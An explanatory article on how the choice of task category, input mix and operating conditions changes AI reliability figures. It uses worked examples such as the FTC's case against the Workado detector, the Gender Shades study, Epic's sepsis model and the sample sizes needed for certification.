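# Choosing task categories for stating the reliability of AI systems

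## Why does a reliability figure depend on the task category?

The reliability of an AI system is the probability that it does what the task requires on a case drawn from a stated task category, meaning the set of tasks, inputs and operating conditions that the figure is supposed to describe. Buyers and regulators use such figures to decide whether a system is good enough for a job, such as spotting obstacles on a railway line, reading a scan or answering customers' questions. Each figure applies only to its own category, and the same system can score 95% in one category and 40% in another.

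Engineers tied reliability to conditions of use long before anyone applied the idea to AI. A pump rated for cold water at a certain pressure, for example, has no rating for hot acid. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies the engineers' definition to AI. Under this definition, a system is reliable if it performs its intended function dependably, for a stated period and in stated operating conditions, and if clear evidence supports this. By the paper's account, a reliability claim is valid only if it has a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use (the "operational envelope") and documented evidence.

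The period is easy to overlook because most AI test results give a success rate per case. For AI systems, a period can be a number of miles, task-hours or calls to a software tool. If failures are independent, a system that handles 99% of cases correctly gets through 100 cases without a failure only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Independence is doubtful, because Pan and colleagues point out that failures in field records often depend on one another.

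### Capability, accuracy and reliability

Average accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, measures capability, or what a system can do, but people often read it as reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The paper's reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability, so it is not the probability of success that a certifier would want to state. One of its components is still very useful for thinking about task categories.

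To measure outcome consistency, evaluators run each task several times, take the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose agent X always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20, while agent Y has an 80% chance of completing each task. Both have a mean accuracy of 80%, but X's consistency is 1 and Y's is 0.36. If someone can identify what X's 80 tasks have in common, they can define a category in which X always succeeds. No category chosen from these tasks would raise Y's success rate above 80%.

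However, a model can answer consistently and still often be wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes a test in which four commercial models identified which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. In its fast mode, Gemini gave the same answer on repeated runs 96% of the time but was right 43% of the time.

A score on one test set also leaves unclear what it measures. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. In ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance on a broader population of similar questions. Reliability in a task category is a claim about generalized accuracy,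 so it depends on which questions someone decides to count as similar.

### What a complete claim fixes

Someone who wants to check a reliability claim, or to prove it wrong, needs to know all of the following:

- The system version. Evidence holds for the exact configuration that produced it. If the developer changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a workflow, Pan and colleagues want the change documented and every affected part tested again.

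- The task, described closely enough that two testers would set the same exercise. "Understands rotation" is too loose. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models that process both images and text could tell whether an object had rotated 84.2% of the time. On two tests of how far it had rotated, they averaged 37.1% and 39.2%, where guessing would give 33.3% and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%.

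- The input distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs.

- The operating conditions. These include who uses the system and with what training, which tools it can call, and which settings are switched on. For automated vehicles and trains the established term is the operational design domain: the roads or tracks, weather, time of day and so on in which the system is designed to work.

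- The success criterion. Say a system answers 80 questions correctly, answers 5 wrongly and declines to answer 15. Its success rate is 80% if a refusal counts as a failure, 95% if it counts as a success, and 94% if the tester leaves refusals out. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. They would also count a correct output as a failure if the system broke a privacy rule or exceeded its permissions on the way to it.

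- The reliability threshold, the minimum at which the system counts as reliable for the use in question. Nine in ten may do for sorting holiday photographs. In civil aviation, as Rabanser and colleagues report, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

- The period. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, recalls the programs that forecast demand for products accurately until the covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks and the forecasts went badly wrong.

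Most published figures specify two or three of these and leave readers to guess the rest, which they usually do in the system's favor.

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a system meets set requirements. An audit is an examination of a system, or of claims about it, by someone other than the team that built it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) lists questions for developers, including how the model performs across different groups and how the team measured its generalizability.

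### How the mix of cases moves the figure

Divide a category into subgroups that do not overlap and that together cover all of it. Let w be the share of cases in each subgroup and r the system's reliability there. Then the reliability in the whole category is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

with the shares adding up to 1. The r's describe how the system performs on each kind of case. The w's describe the world, or the test set, and have nothing to do with the system. So anyone who picks the test cases also picks half of the formula, whether they mean to or not.

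*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a made-up example of a classifier that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. It gets 95% of the cats and 85% of the dogs right, and the supplier has promised a customer 90% accuracy. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each pick 1,000 images. One happens to pick mostly cats and the other mostly dogs.

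| Set of 1,000 images | Cats | Dogs | Accuracy | Against a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 900 | 100 | 94% | passes |
| Second tester | 100 | 900 | 86% | fails |
| Actual mix in Germany | 571 | 429 | 90.7% | passes |

Both testers labelled their images and did their sums correctly. The bottom row uses a ratio of three dogs to four cats, which Wiesbrock gives as roughly the German one. With these rates, the accuracy is 85% plus ten percentage points times the share of cats, so the system passes if at least half of the animals are cats and fails otherwise. The same product would therefore fail in a country with more dogs than cats. A tester who used equal numbers of each, as techniques for covering every combination of features tend to do, would get exactly 90%.

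The testers could have corrected their results by computing the two rates separately and weighting them by the true ratio. This works if they kept the counts for each animal, if someone knows the true ratio, and if each subgroup contains enough cases. The third condition is a problem here. In a sample of 1,000 with the German proportions, the standard error of the accuracy (the typical size of its chance fluctuation) is about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the 0.7 points by which the system clears the threshold. If the first tester reweights a sample with only 100 dogs, the standard error rises to about 1.6 points. So even with the right weights, 1,000 images are too few to determine whether this system passes.

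Reweighting also takes for granted that 85% is *the* rate for dogs. It may itself be an average. Suppose that a third of the dogs are black and that the classifier gets 65% of black dogs and 95% of other dogs right. That averages out at 85%. In a town where half of the dogs are black, the rate for dogs drops to 80%, and a tester who weighted cats and dogs perfectly would still report the wrong figure. The formula applies again inside each subgroup, and nothing in it tells the tester when to stop dividing. (Wiesbrock's own test method, which samples cases in proportion to how often they occur, comes with a proposed stopping rule.)

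Real results can be more lopsided than this. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* reports that each model's errors on eye charts clustered on one direction. When every symbol on the chart pointed up, GPT read it almost perfectly, while Claude and Gemini in their fast modes got essentially nothing right. Claude's most common wrong answer was "down", so it would presumably have scored very well on a chart full of downward symbols, though this is a guess.

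### How the better system becomes the worse one

Buyers often care less about the exact figure than about which of two systems is better. That ranking can also change with the mix of tasks, unless one system is at least as good as the other in every subgroup of tasks.

Suppose system A is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones, while system B is right on 95% of routine cases and 80% of hard ones. A is four percentage points more accurate than B on routine cases and twenty points less accurate on hard ones, so their overall accuracy is equal when routine cases are five times as common as hard ones, or five sixths of the total. A is more accurate overall only when routine cases make up a larger share than that.

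| Share of routine cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| 90% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| 83.3% (five sixths) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 87.3% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 79.5% | 87.5% |

Which product is acceptable also depends on the reliability the customer requires. If the customer requires 90%, B passes when at least two thirds of the cases are routine, while A passes only when at least about 77% are. Between those two shares, only B is acceptable. If the customer requires 96%, B can never pass, because it is only 95% reliable even on routine cases, while A passes when at least about 92% of the cases are routine. A supplier who is free to choose the test mix can therefore choose which product wins without falsifying any results.

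*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares image models across changes of camera viewpoint. DINOv3 generally performed best, but it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme changes of viewpoint. The overall ranking would be a poor guide for someone who mainly works with images like these.

Operating conditions can reverse a ranking even when the inputs stay the same. In the eye-chart test, GPT led when the models answered quickly, with 97.0% of symbols correct. Grok led with 96.6% when the models took extra time to reason, which made the wait up to eleven times as long. A claim about which model reads these charts best therefore has to specify the reasoning mode.

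### Conditions outside the test: the strange poses

Changing the mix of cases can only move the figure between the lowest and highest subgroup rates. Larger shifts come from kinds of cases that the test set did not contain. The best-known demonstration of this is old, but later work followed its pattern.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, on images rendered from detailed 3D models of 30 traffic objects. Twenty were vehicles, such as school buses and fire trucks, and the rest were street items, such as traffic lights. They first showed the classifier 36 ordinary views of each object, upright, at three distances and turned in steps of 30 degrees. It got 83.23% right, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the images was not a great obstacle.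 When they chose rotations and positions at random, the classifier got 3.09% right for the median object.

This is the source of the often-repeated statement that such networks fail on 97% of the poses of familiar objects. In some cases, turning the object eight to ten degrees about a single axis was enough to make a correct answer wrong. Changing the lighting made little difference to accuracy.

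The 3.09% figure depends on its input distribution just as the 83.23% figure does, so it is not the system's "real" reliability. To get it, Alcorn and colleagues gave equal weight to every orientation and every position in a large region in front of the camera, a distribution that no road has. The region included places far from the camera, where an object takes up little of the picture, and the correct answers clustered at close range, so some of the 97% error rate is due to small objects rather than strange angles. If 99 of every 100 objects in front of a camera are in ordinary views, and the 3.09% median is treated as an average, the weighted sum comes to about 82%. The remaining object may be an overturned bus across the lane, but the formula weights cases only by how often they occur, not by how much harm a failure would do.

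Buijsman bases a philosophical argument on results like these, because a belief based on an AI system's output can come from a process that is reliable over a limited range of inputs but unreliable over the full range.

Less of this holds for naming objects now than in 2018. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and models pictures of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, with a choice of two names for each. People with unlimited time got 98.9% of the rotated objects right, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7%. The best of the five pure image classifiers got 70.1%, where guessing gives 50%, although four of the five got every upright object right.

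Even here the category affects the number. Ollikka and colleagues picked nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five classifiers scored 82%. Ollikka and colleagues also cite an earlier measurement in which EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. That is far below 97%, though the two studies may not have sampled poses in the same way.

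Image models also used to perform badly on images distorted by blur, mosaics and other effects. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models now matched or beat people on many distorted images, including kinds of distortion that were probably not in their training data. Anyone who still quotes the 2018 results as a verdict on AI vision in general is leaving out a necessary part of the claim, the system version.

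Ordinary image classifiers still have trouble with changes in viewpoint. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 classifiers on objects from 100 ImageNet classes, with 5,000 images per object, while varying nine features of the scene independently. Distance from the camera and the camera's height angle were among the three strongest influences on failure in every model, however well the model did on ImageNet. Two of the networks, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, had matching accuracy both on ImageNet and across the varied scenes, but differed markedly in their sensitivity to the brightness of the light and the colour saturation of the background. Two systems with the same overall accuracy can therefore perform differently when the lighting changes. All 20 models were trained only on ImageNet, so the result is not direct evidence about the large multimodal models of 2026, which handle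 both text and images.

Those models also struggle in a harder task when the viewpoint changes. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), the model has to pick out a scene it has studied from several options, sometimes seen from a new direction. GPT-5.6 Luna was right 100% of the time when the direction stayed the same, 35% after a change of either 45 or 90 degrees, 10% at 135 degrees and 45% at 180 degrees. Its average over the five directions, weighted equally, is 45%. Accuracy pooled across all models fell from 61% with no change to 15% at 135 degrees, which is worse than chance. There were only 100 trials, so the percentage for each direction rests on roughly 20 scenes and could easily be off by ten points or more. An error of that size would not explain GPT-5.6 Luna's fall from 100% to 35%.

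The 2018 figures are out of date, but the pattern behind them still holds. Newer systems have moved the boundary from naming a bus on its side to recognising a rearranged view of a whole scene. A tester who tests only inside it will still get a flattering figure, which will be correct for the category in which it was measured.

### Too broad and too narrow

A category is too broad if the system meets the threshold on average but falls below it on some kinds of case, or if the category includes kinds of case that nobody tested. "Photographs of cats and dogs in Germany" is too broad in the first way for a threshold of 90%, because the system's rate is 90.7% overall but 85% for dogs. "Traffic objects" would have been too broad in the second way for Inception-v3 if somebody had tested only the usual views and then made a claim about every view.

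A category is too narrow if it is too small to test, too small to be useful, or drawn around cases already known to succeed. Galella and colleagues incidentally provide an extreme example of the third problem. To check that their 3D objects were recognisable at all, they had a search program adjust the camera, lighting and background for each object until a classifier identified it correctly. ResNet-50 recognised 2,604 of the 2,618 objects this way, or 99.5%. This is a sensible check on the objects, but it would be worthless as a reliability figure for "objects in suitable scenes", because the classifier's successes determine which scenes count as suitable.

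Most over-narrow categories are less blatant. The supplier of the pet classifier could drop dogs and certify it for cats only, which raises the figure from 90.7% to 95%. The new figure is accurate, and the category is easy to describe and test. But the share of use covered, meaning the fraction of real-use cases that fall inside the stated category, drops from all of the photographs to four sevenths. The customer has no reliability figure for the other three sevenths, and somebody still has to separate the cats from the dogs before the certificate applies.

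## What goes wrong when the category is too broad?

The remedy for an over-broad category depends on what made it too broad. A supplier whose claim goes beyond its tests has to run more tests or narrow the claim. A supplier that tested every kind of case but published only the average just has to publish the results for each kind.

### A detector tested on abstracts and sold to marketers

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against Workado, a company whose claim about its AI-text detector went well beyond its tests. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that the detector could predict with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The advertisements said it could spot writing by systems including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and described it as "Trained on blog posts, Wikipedia, essays,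 and more". Workado aimed the product mainly at advertisers, marketers, students and other writers.

Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model behind the detector. They developed it for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half by human researchers and half by ChatGPT, then used held-out data to test it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two. The FTC alleges that Workado took its 98.3% from the academic results alone and ran no tests of its own on marketing copy or on text from other AI systems. The students' other published results showed the problem.

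The FTC has described the often-quoted figure of 53% in two ways. When it announced the proposed settlement, it called 53% the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model recognised as AI-written. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also ties the figure to AI-written text. The complaint's measure of accuracy includes human-written texts as well, and the students' best result on that measure was 74.5%.

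| Figure | What it measures | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | Share of all texts labelled correctly | Academic |
| 74.5% | Share of all texts labelled correctly (best result) | Non-academic, human and AI |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written texts labelled as AI-written | Non-academic, AI only |

The two lower figures suggest how well the model recognised human writing. If both figures come from the same test, and half of the non-academic test texts were human, as in the training data, then the model labelled 95.8% of the human texts correctly, because the average of 95.8% and 53.2% is 74.5%. On these assumptions, it mislabelled about 4% of human texts as AI-written, whereas a coin toss would mislabel half. Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that the product did no better than a coin toss. That is fair only for AI-written text, half of which a coin toss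 would label correctly.

On the same assumptions, the detector's accuracy would depend heavily on who was using it. It would be about 53% for a marketer who only checks drafts written by ChatGPT. On a website where one text in ten is AI-written, it would be 91.5%, but a program that labelled every text "human" would reach 90%.

The FTC's account remains an allegation. In the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, Workado admits only the facts that give the agency jurisdiction and neither admits nor denies the rest. The FTC announced that the commissioners approved the order 3–0. The order imposes no fine, but it forbids Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has competent and reliable evidence. A breach can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

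The most useful part of the order for choosing task categories requires Workado to keep all documents on why its test data are "sufficient and appropriate given the expected use cases", including why the distribution of the data is appropriate. In effect, if the company relies on a test to support a claim, it must be able to show why it chose that category of text.

However, customers may not see this reasoning. In its analysis of the proposed order, the FTC described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim. The order as issued refers to this provision by name but does not contain it. Two advocacy groups also asked for independent testing of the detector. The FTC declined, saying the order already required adequate evidence.

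Legal 500's *NAD’s AI-washing Cases Remind Advertisers To Qualify Performance Claims* (2026) interprets the FTC's position to be that Workado should have limited its accuracy claim to academic writing. The narrower claim would have matched the test, but it would have been of little use to customers who wanted to check marketing copy.

### How much the kind of text matters

Some detectors work on many kinds of text, so Workado's problem was not inevitable. In a University of Chicago working paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source one, RoBERTa. This RoBERTa was trained on the output of GPT-2, an early language model, and is not the similarly named model that Workado used.

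They collected 1,992 human-written passages of six kinds, all from before 2020 so that no modern AI could have written them. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. The table gives the share of human passages that each detector wrongly labelled as AI-written.

| Kind of text | Human passages | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | Pangram | RoBERTa |
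|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 30.6% |
| Blogs | 200 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 64.9% |
| News | 300 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| Novels | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 51.8% |
| Résumés | 192 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69.1% |

Pangram also missed little AI-written text. Its highest miss rate was 2%, on restaurant reviews by Gemini. A claim that Pangram is at least 98% reliable on each of these six kinds of text would fit the study's results, so a broad category is not a fault in itself.

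GPTZero is a more typical case. It missed none of the AI-written résumés but 7% of Gemini's restaurant reviews. Weighted by the number of passages, its rate of false accusation is about 0.7%, but half of the passages are excerpts from novels, and few buyers need to screen novels. A shop that screens product reviews should expect something closer to 2.4%, or 24 false accusations per thousand human reviews instead of 7. (Even this is a rough figure. It rests on about five mistakes in 200 reviews, so the true rate could easily be 1% or 5%.)

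RoBERTa's results on résumés show why a buyer needs to know both error rates for each kind of text. It missed only 0.5% of the résumés written by the two Claude models, but it also labelled 69% of the human résumés as AI-written. Its low miss rate came mostly from labelling most résumés as AI-written, whoever wrote them.

These results also somewhat overstate the accuracy of all four detectors. A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector and each kind of text, choosing whichever worked best on the same passages they used to measure errors. OriginalityAI's best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. With thresholds chosen this way, it missed at most 4.4% of the Claude Opus 4 passages of any kind, compared with 37% when the threshold was 0.5 for everything.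 The low error rates therefore apply to users who know what kind of text they have and adjust the threshold to suit it. Someone who checks a mixture of texts without adjusting the threshold could get far worse results.

Miss rates also depend on length. GPTZero missed between 0.5% and 5% of all AI-written Amazon reviews, depending on which model wrote them, but between 1.5% and 13.4% of those under 50 words. GPTZero missed 44% of very short news items by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 22%. But all the miss rates for short news items are multiples of one ninth, so they probably come from only nine items per model. OriginalityAI refused to score some of the short passages, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. For a customer, a refusal may well be better than an untested score.

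None of the six kinds of text is a student essay. Universities are obvious customers for a detector that did well in a Chicago study, and the FTC's first example of the harm detectors can do is a student wrongly accused of cheating. Even with a much better product than Workado's, a vendor that quoted these results to a university as its accuracy on coursework would be doing what the FTC accused Workado of doing.

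### Conditions left out of advertisements

Advertisers can claim more than their evidence supports by leaving out the conditions under which a feature works, or by measuring something other than what they promise. The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, has handled several such cases.

A refrigerator maker advertised that its AI feature "automatically recognizes" food, so that owners "always know" what is inside. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, the feature recognised only 37 specific foods, and only when they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. That excluded leftovers in an opaque box and anything in the door. Mondaq does not name the company, but it is almost certainly Samsung. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator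 Claims Supported* (2025), Samsung agreed during the National Advertising Division (NAD) inquiry to change its claims for its AI Vision Inside feature. The NAD therefore did not rule on whether those claims were true, but for compliance purposes it treats the changes as if it had recommended them.

The NAD examined the evidence for a baby monitor meant to detect crying, laughing and movement. Mondaq's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny Of AI Advertising Claims* reports that the monitor detected about 89% of laughs and 78% of cries in the company's own tests. It worked only at certain distances and with the baby in the camera's view. Suppose that a tenth of a baby's cries come when it is out of view and that the monitor misses all of these. It would then detect about 70% of cries over the whole night, which is the figure that matters to parents. In December 2025 the NAD recommended that the company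 clearly disclose the limits on distance and camera view.

A claim can go beyond its evidence even when there is a lot of data. SafelyYou, which sells a system for detecting falls in homes for older people, had data on more than 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities. The NAD still rejected the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls", according to *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, an account of the August 2026 decision by the law firm Kilpatrick. The company had acknowledged in its own report that its data did not show causation. The NAD accepted a claim of 40% fewer falls and 80% fewer emergency-room visits "in the senior living communities we serve". Limiting the claim to those communities made it fit the data better, but it is arguably still a causal claim if readers take it to mean that the system produced the reduction.

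In September 2026 the NAD decided a dispute between the hearing-aid makers Starkey and Sonova over a less obvious kind of mismatch. Sonova had challenged Starkey's advertising claims that its Omega AI hearing aid was "better than the rest in noisy conditions", with an advantage of up to 6.5 decibels in speech intelligibility. According to Kelley Drye's *NAD Addresses Whether Advertisers Can Use AI To Substantiate Claims* (2026), Starkey put hearing aids on a dummy head, recorded their output in noisy settings, and measured how many words Whisper, a speech-to-text program, recognised.

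Starkey argued that software is more consistent than human listeners and can take far more measurements than people would tolerate. The NAD was open to this in principle. But customers would take the claim to be about people following a conversation in a noisy room, and Starkey had no evidence that Whisper's results matched what wearers hear. Starkey had acknowledged in its own paper that the method needed more validation. The comparison was also out of date, because four of the five competing brands in the test had updated their leading models by the time of the dispute. The NAD recommended that Starkey discontinue the claims, but left it free to use AI tests for "carefully tailored claims".

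The decision also concerned people whom a headline in effect left out. According to Legal 500, Starkey based its claim of "better hearing all around" on a study in which more than 40% of people had no preference between hearing aids. The NAD allows at most 20% to have no preference when a company makes an unqualified claim about what people prefer.

### When the average covers people who fare differently

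In all of these cases, the seller lacked evidence for part of the claim. The other fault is giving buyers a misleading average despite having results for every group. The best-known example is in face analysis.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped them by sex and by lighter or darker skin. IBM's system was right 87.9% of the time overall, but its accuracy was 99.7% for lighter-skinned men, 92.9% for lighter-skinned women, 88.0% for darker-skinned men and 65.3% for darker-skinned women.

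The overall figure could have been much higher with a different mix of photographs. If 70% had shown lighter-skinned men, 20% lighter-skinned women, 8% darker-skinned men and 2% darker-skinned women, it would have been 96.7%, with the same system and the same error rate for each group. Buolamwini and Gebru's more balanced set of faces made the average less misleading, but it still took the breakdown by group to show where the errors were.

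Gender Shades divided faces by sex and skin colour together. IBM's gender classifier was about 80% accurate for all women and 78% for all darker-skinned people, so a tester who checked sex and skin colour separately would have found two moderately weak groups and missed a much weaker one, darker-skinned women. The number of combinations grows quickly with more features, and finding the weak ones becomes a separate statistical problem.

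The 2018 figures are out of date. When Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' systems again for a study published in 2019, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35% to about 17%, and Microsoft's from about 21% to under 2%. Publishing the breakdown may have contributed to these improvements, though a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it.

Guessing someone's sex from a photograph is also a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US standards institute NIST tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that the rate of false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Many algorithms produced more false matches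 for East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several algorithms from China did not. A buyer therefore could not assume that every product would perform badly on the same groups.

How much a false match or a missed match matters depends on how face recognition is used. On a phone, a false match lets a stranger in, and a missed match makes the owner type a passcode. In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. A vendor that publishes one accuracy figure has averaged over different groups of people and different kinds of error. Such claims still attract customers, but they also draw scrutiny from regulators. Legal 500 mentions an FTC case against IntelliVision, which the agency accused of lacking adequate evidence that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market.

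### A hospital is a subgroup too

Developers often evaluate medical software at several hospitals and report a range or an average. But hospitals differ in their patients and in how they treat them, so an average is not useful to a hospital whose patients it does not describe.

Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, where the score is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk rating than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where the model scored 0.63. At the alert setting they studied, it raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis.

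The Michigan result showed that the developer's range did not cover every hospital where a customer might install the model. Results from one hospital cannot establish how the model performed elsewhere, and some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of when sepsis begins.

The timing of the prediction also made a large difference. Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that Epic's model scored 0.87 at Michigan when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Later predictions can draw on signs that doctors already suspect an infection, such as the tests and treatments they have ordered. A warning is most useful before doctors suspect an infection, but the score for the whole stay also counts later warnings.

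Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and, according to the health news outlet STAT, recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it with patients. Local training may well improve the predictions, but it also makes one hospital's results less useful for judging another hospital's version, so each buyer needs to test the model locally.

### When an average is enough

A buyer might object that most of this matters little to a firm that makes decisions in bulk. If the firm puts a million cases through a system with a 3% error rate, it will get about 30,000 errors however they are distributed among subgroups, and it needs only the average rate to budget for them.

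For some purchases, a single reliability figure for a broad category is enough. Suppose an online shop uses AI to sort product photographs into departments, every mistake costs the same few cents, and the shop knows from its records what kinds of photographs it will receive. Breaking the figure down by product would not change whether the system is worth buying.

Jabarian and Imas also make reasonable use of an average when they compare the detectors' costs. They calculate that each AI-written passage caught costs 2.3 cents with Pangram, 4.2 with OriginalityAI and 5.8 with GPTZero. Their formula leaves out the fees for screening human text, so if only a tenth of the texts are AI-written, each catch costs about ten times these amounts. But the same factor applies to all three detectors, so the ranking does not change.

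The objection holds only if errors are about equally serious and the mix of cases stays the same. In AI-text detection, often neither condition holds. On Amazon reviews, for example, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.38% of human reviews and missed 5% of those written by Claude Opus 4 and 5% of those written by Gemini. The table shows what these rates would mean for a site that screens 10,000 reviews.

| | 10% of reviews are AI-written | 1% of reviews are AI-written |
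|---|---|---|
| Human reviews wrongly flagged | 214 | 236 |
| AI-written reviews caught | 950 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 71% |
| Overall accuracy | 97.4% | 97.6% |

When AI-written reviews become rarer, overall accuracy rises slightly, but most of the accusations become false. A site that only hides suspicious reviews may tolerate this. A site that bans the reviewers will mostly ban honest people, and it won't be able to tell from the 97.6% accuracy figure.

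Jabarian and Imas suggest that buyers decide how many false accusations they can accept, then choose the detector that misses the least AI text within that limit. This allows for one kind of error being worse than the other, but the buyer still has to apply the limit to the right category. With the thresholds in their main test, GPTZero would meet a 1% limit on all the human passages together but exceed it on Amazon reviews.

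The mix can also change because people know about the detector. When Jabarian and Imas ran the AI-written passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to look human, GPTZero missed around half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught most. Workado advertised a "pro version" of its detector that would make AI text undetectable. If cheats can buy such tools, past records are a poor guide to next year's mix.

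Even if both conditions hold for the buyer, they may not hold for the people the system judges. A firm's errors are spread over many customers, but a darker-skinned woman using IBM's 2018 system would have faced a one-in-three chance of error, however well it did on other people. A certifier writing for the people being judged as well as for the buyer cannot rely on the average alone.

Even a buyer who cares only about the overall figure has reason to ask for the breakdown, because it shows where human checking would help most. A recruitment site could use GPTZero on résumés, where it made no errors in the Chicago test, and have staff read the shorter texts. With only a pooled figure, the site would have to check all the texts or none.

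## What goes wrong when the category is too narrow?

Separate reliability figures for each kind of case help a buyer only if each figure is based on enough cases. A supplier has a limited testing budget, and each additional category uses part of it. Narrow categories also make it easier to mistake luck for reliability, and they leave the rest of the buyer's work without a figure.

### How many tests one category needs

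Suppose a certifier wants to show that a system is at least 99% reliable in some category, and will fail it on a single error. If the cases are independent and the system's true reliability is r, it gets through n cases without an error with probability rⁿ. The certifier wants any system below 99% to have at most a 5% chance of getting through, which is what "95% confidence" means here. Systems just short of 99% have the best chance, so the certifier needs the smallest n for which

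0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The test needs 299 cases, because 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 requires n to be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or about 298.1. For 99.9%, the same calculation gives 2,995, which matches the figure in the documentation for reliability, a Python package for engineers. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases needed is three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate.

Suppose an insurer wants separate figures for a system that sorts customers' letters. The letters come in five languages and four types, and each is either typed or handwritten, which makes 40 categories.

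| Reliability to show | Tests per category, no errors | Tests for 40 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1,160 |
| 95% | 59 | 2,360 |
| 99% | 299 | 11,960 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 119,800 |

A sixth language would add eight categories and, at the 99% level, another 2,392 tests. Anyone can keep dividing a category until it holds a single case, so the number of tests would eventually exceed any budget.

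A test that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. A system that is 99.9% reliable everywhere has a 74% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error, so it would fail in about ten of the 40 categories. The certifier can allow some errors if the test is longer. Showing 99% reliability with one error allowed takes 473 cases. Under a guide from the standards body ASTM, someone first states the requirement and the confidence level, and the test plan then sets the sample size and the permitted number of failures.

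Many existing test sets are large enough to support one claim about reliability but not ten. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates the difference for tests that try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public test set, the tester can rule out a harm rate of 1%. But if the tester divided those prompts evenly among ten kinds of harm, the same perfect result could not rule out a rate of up to about 5.6% for each kind.

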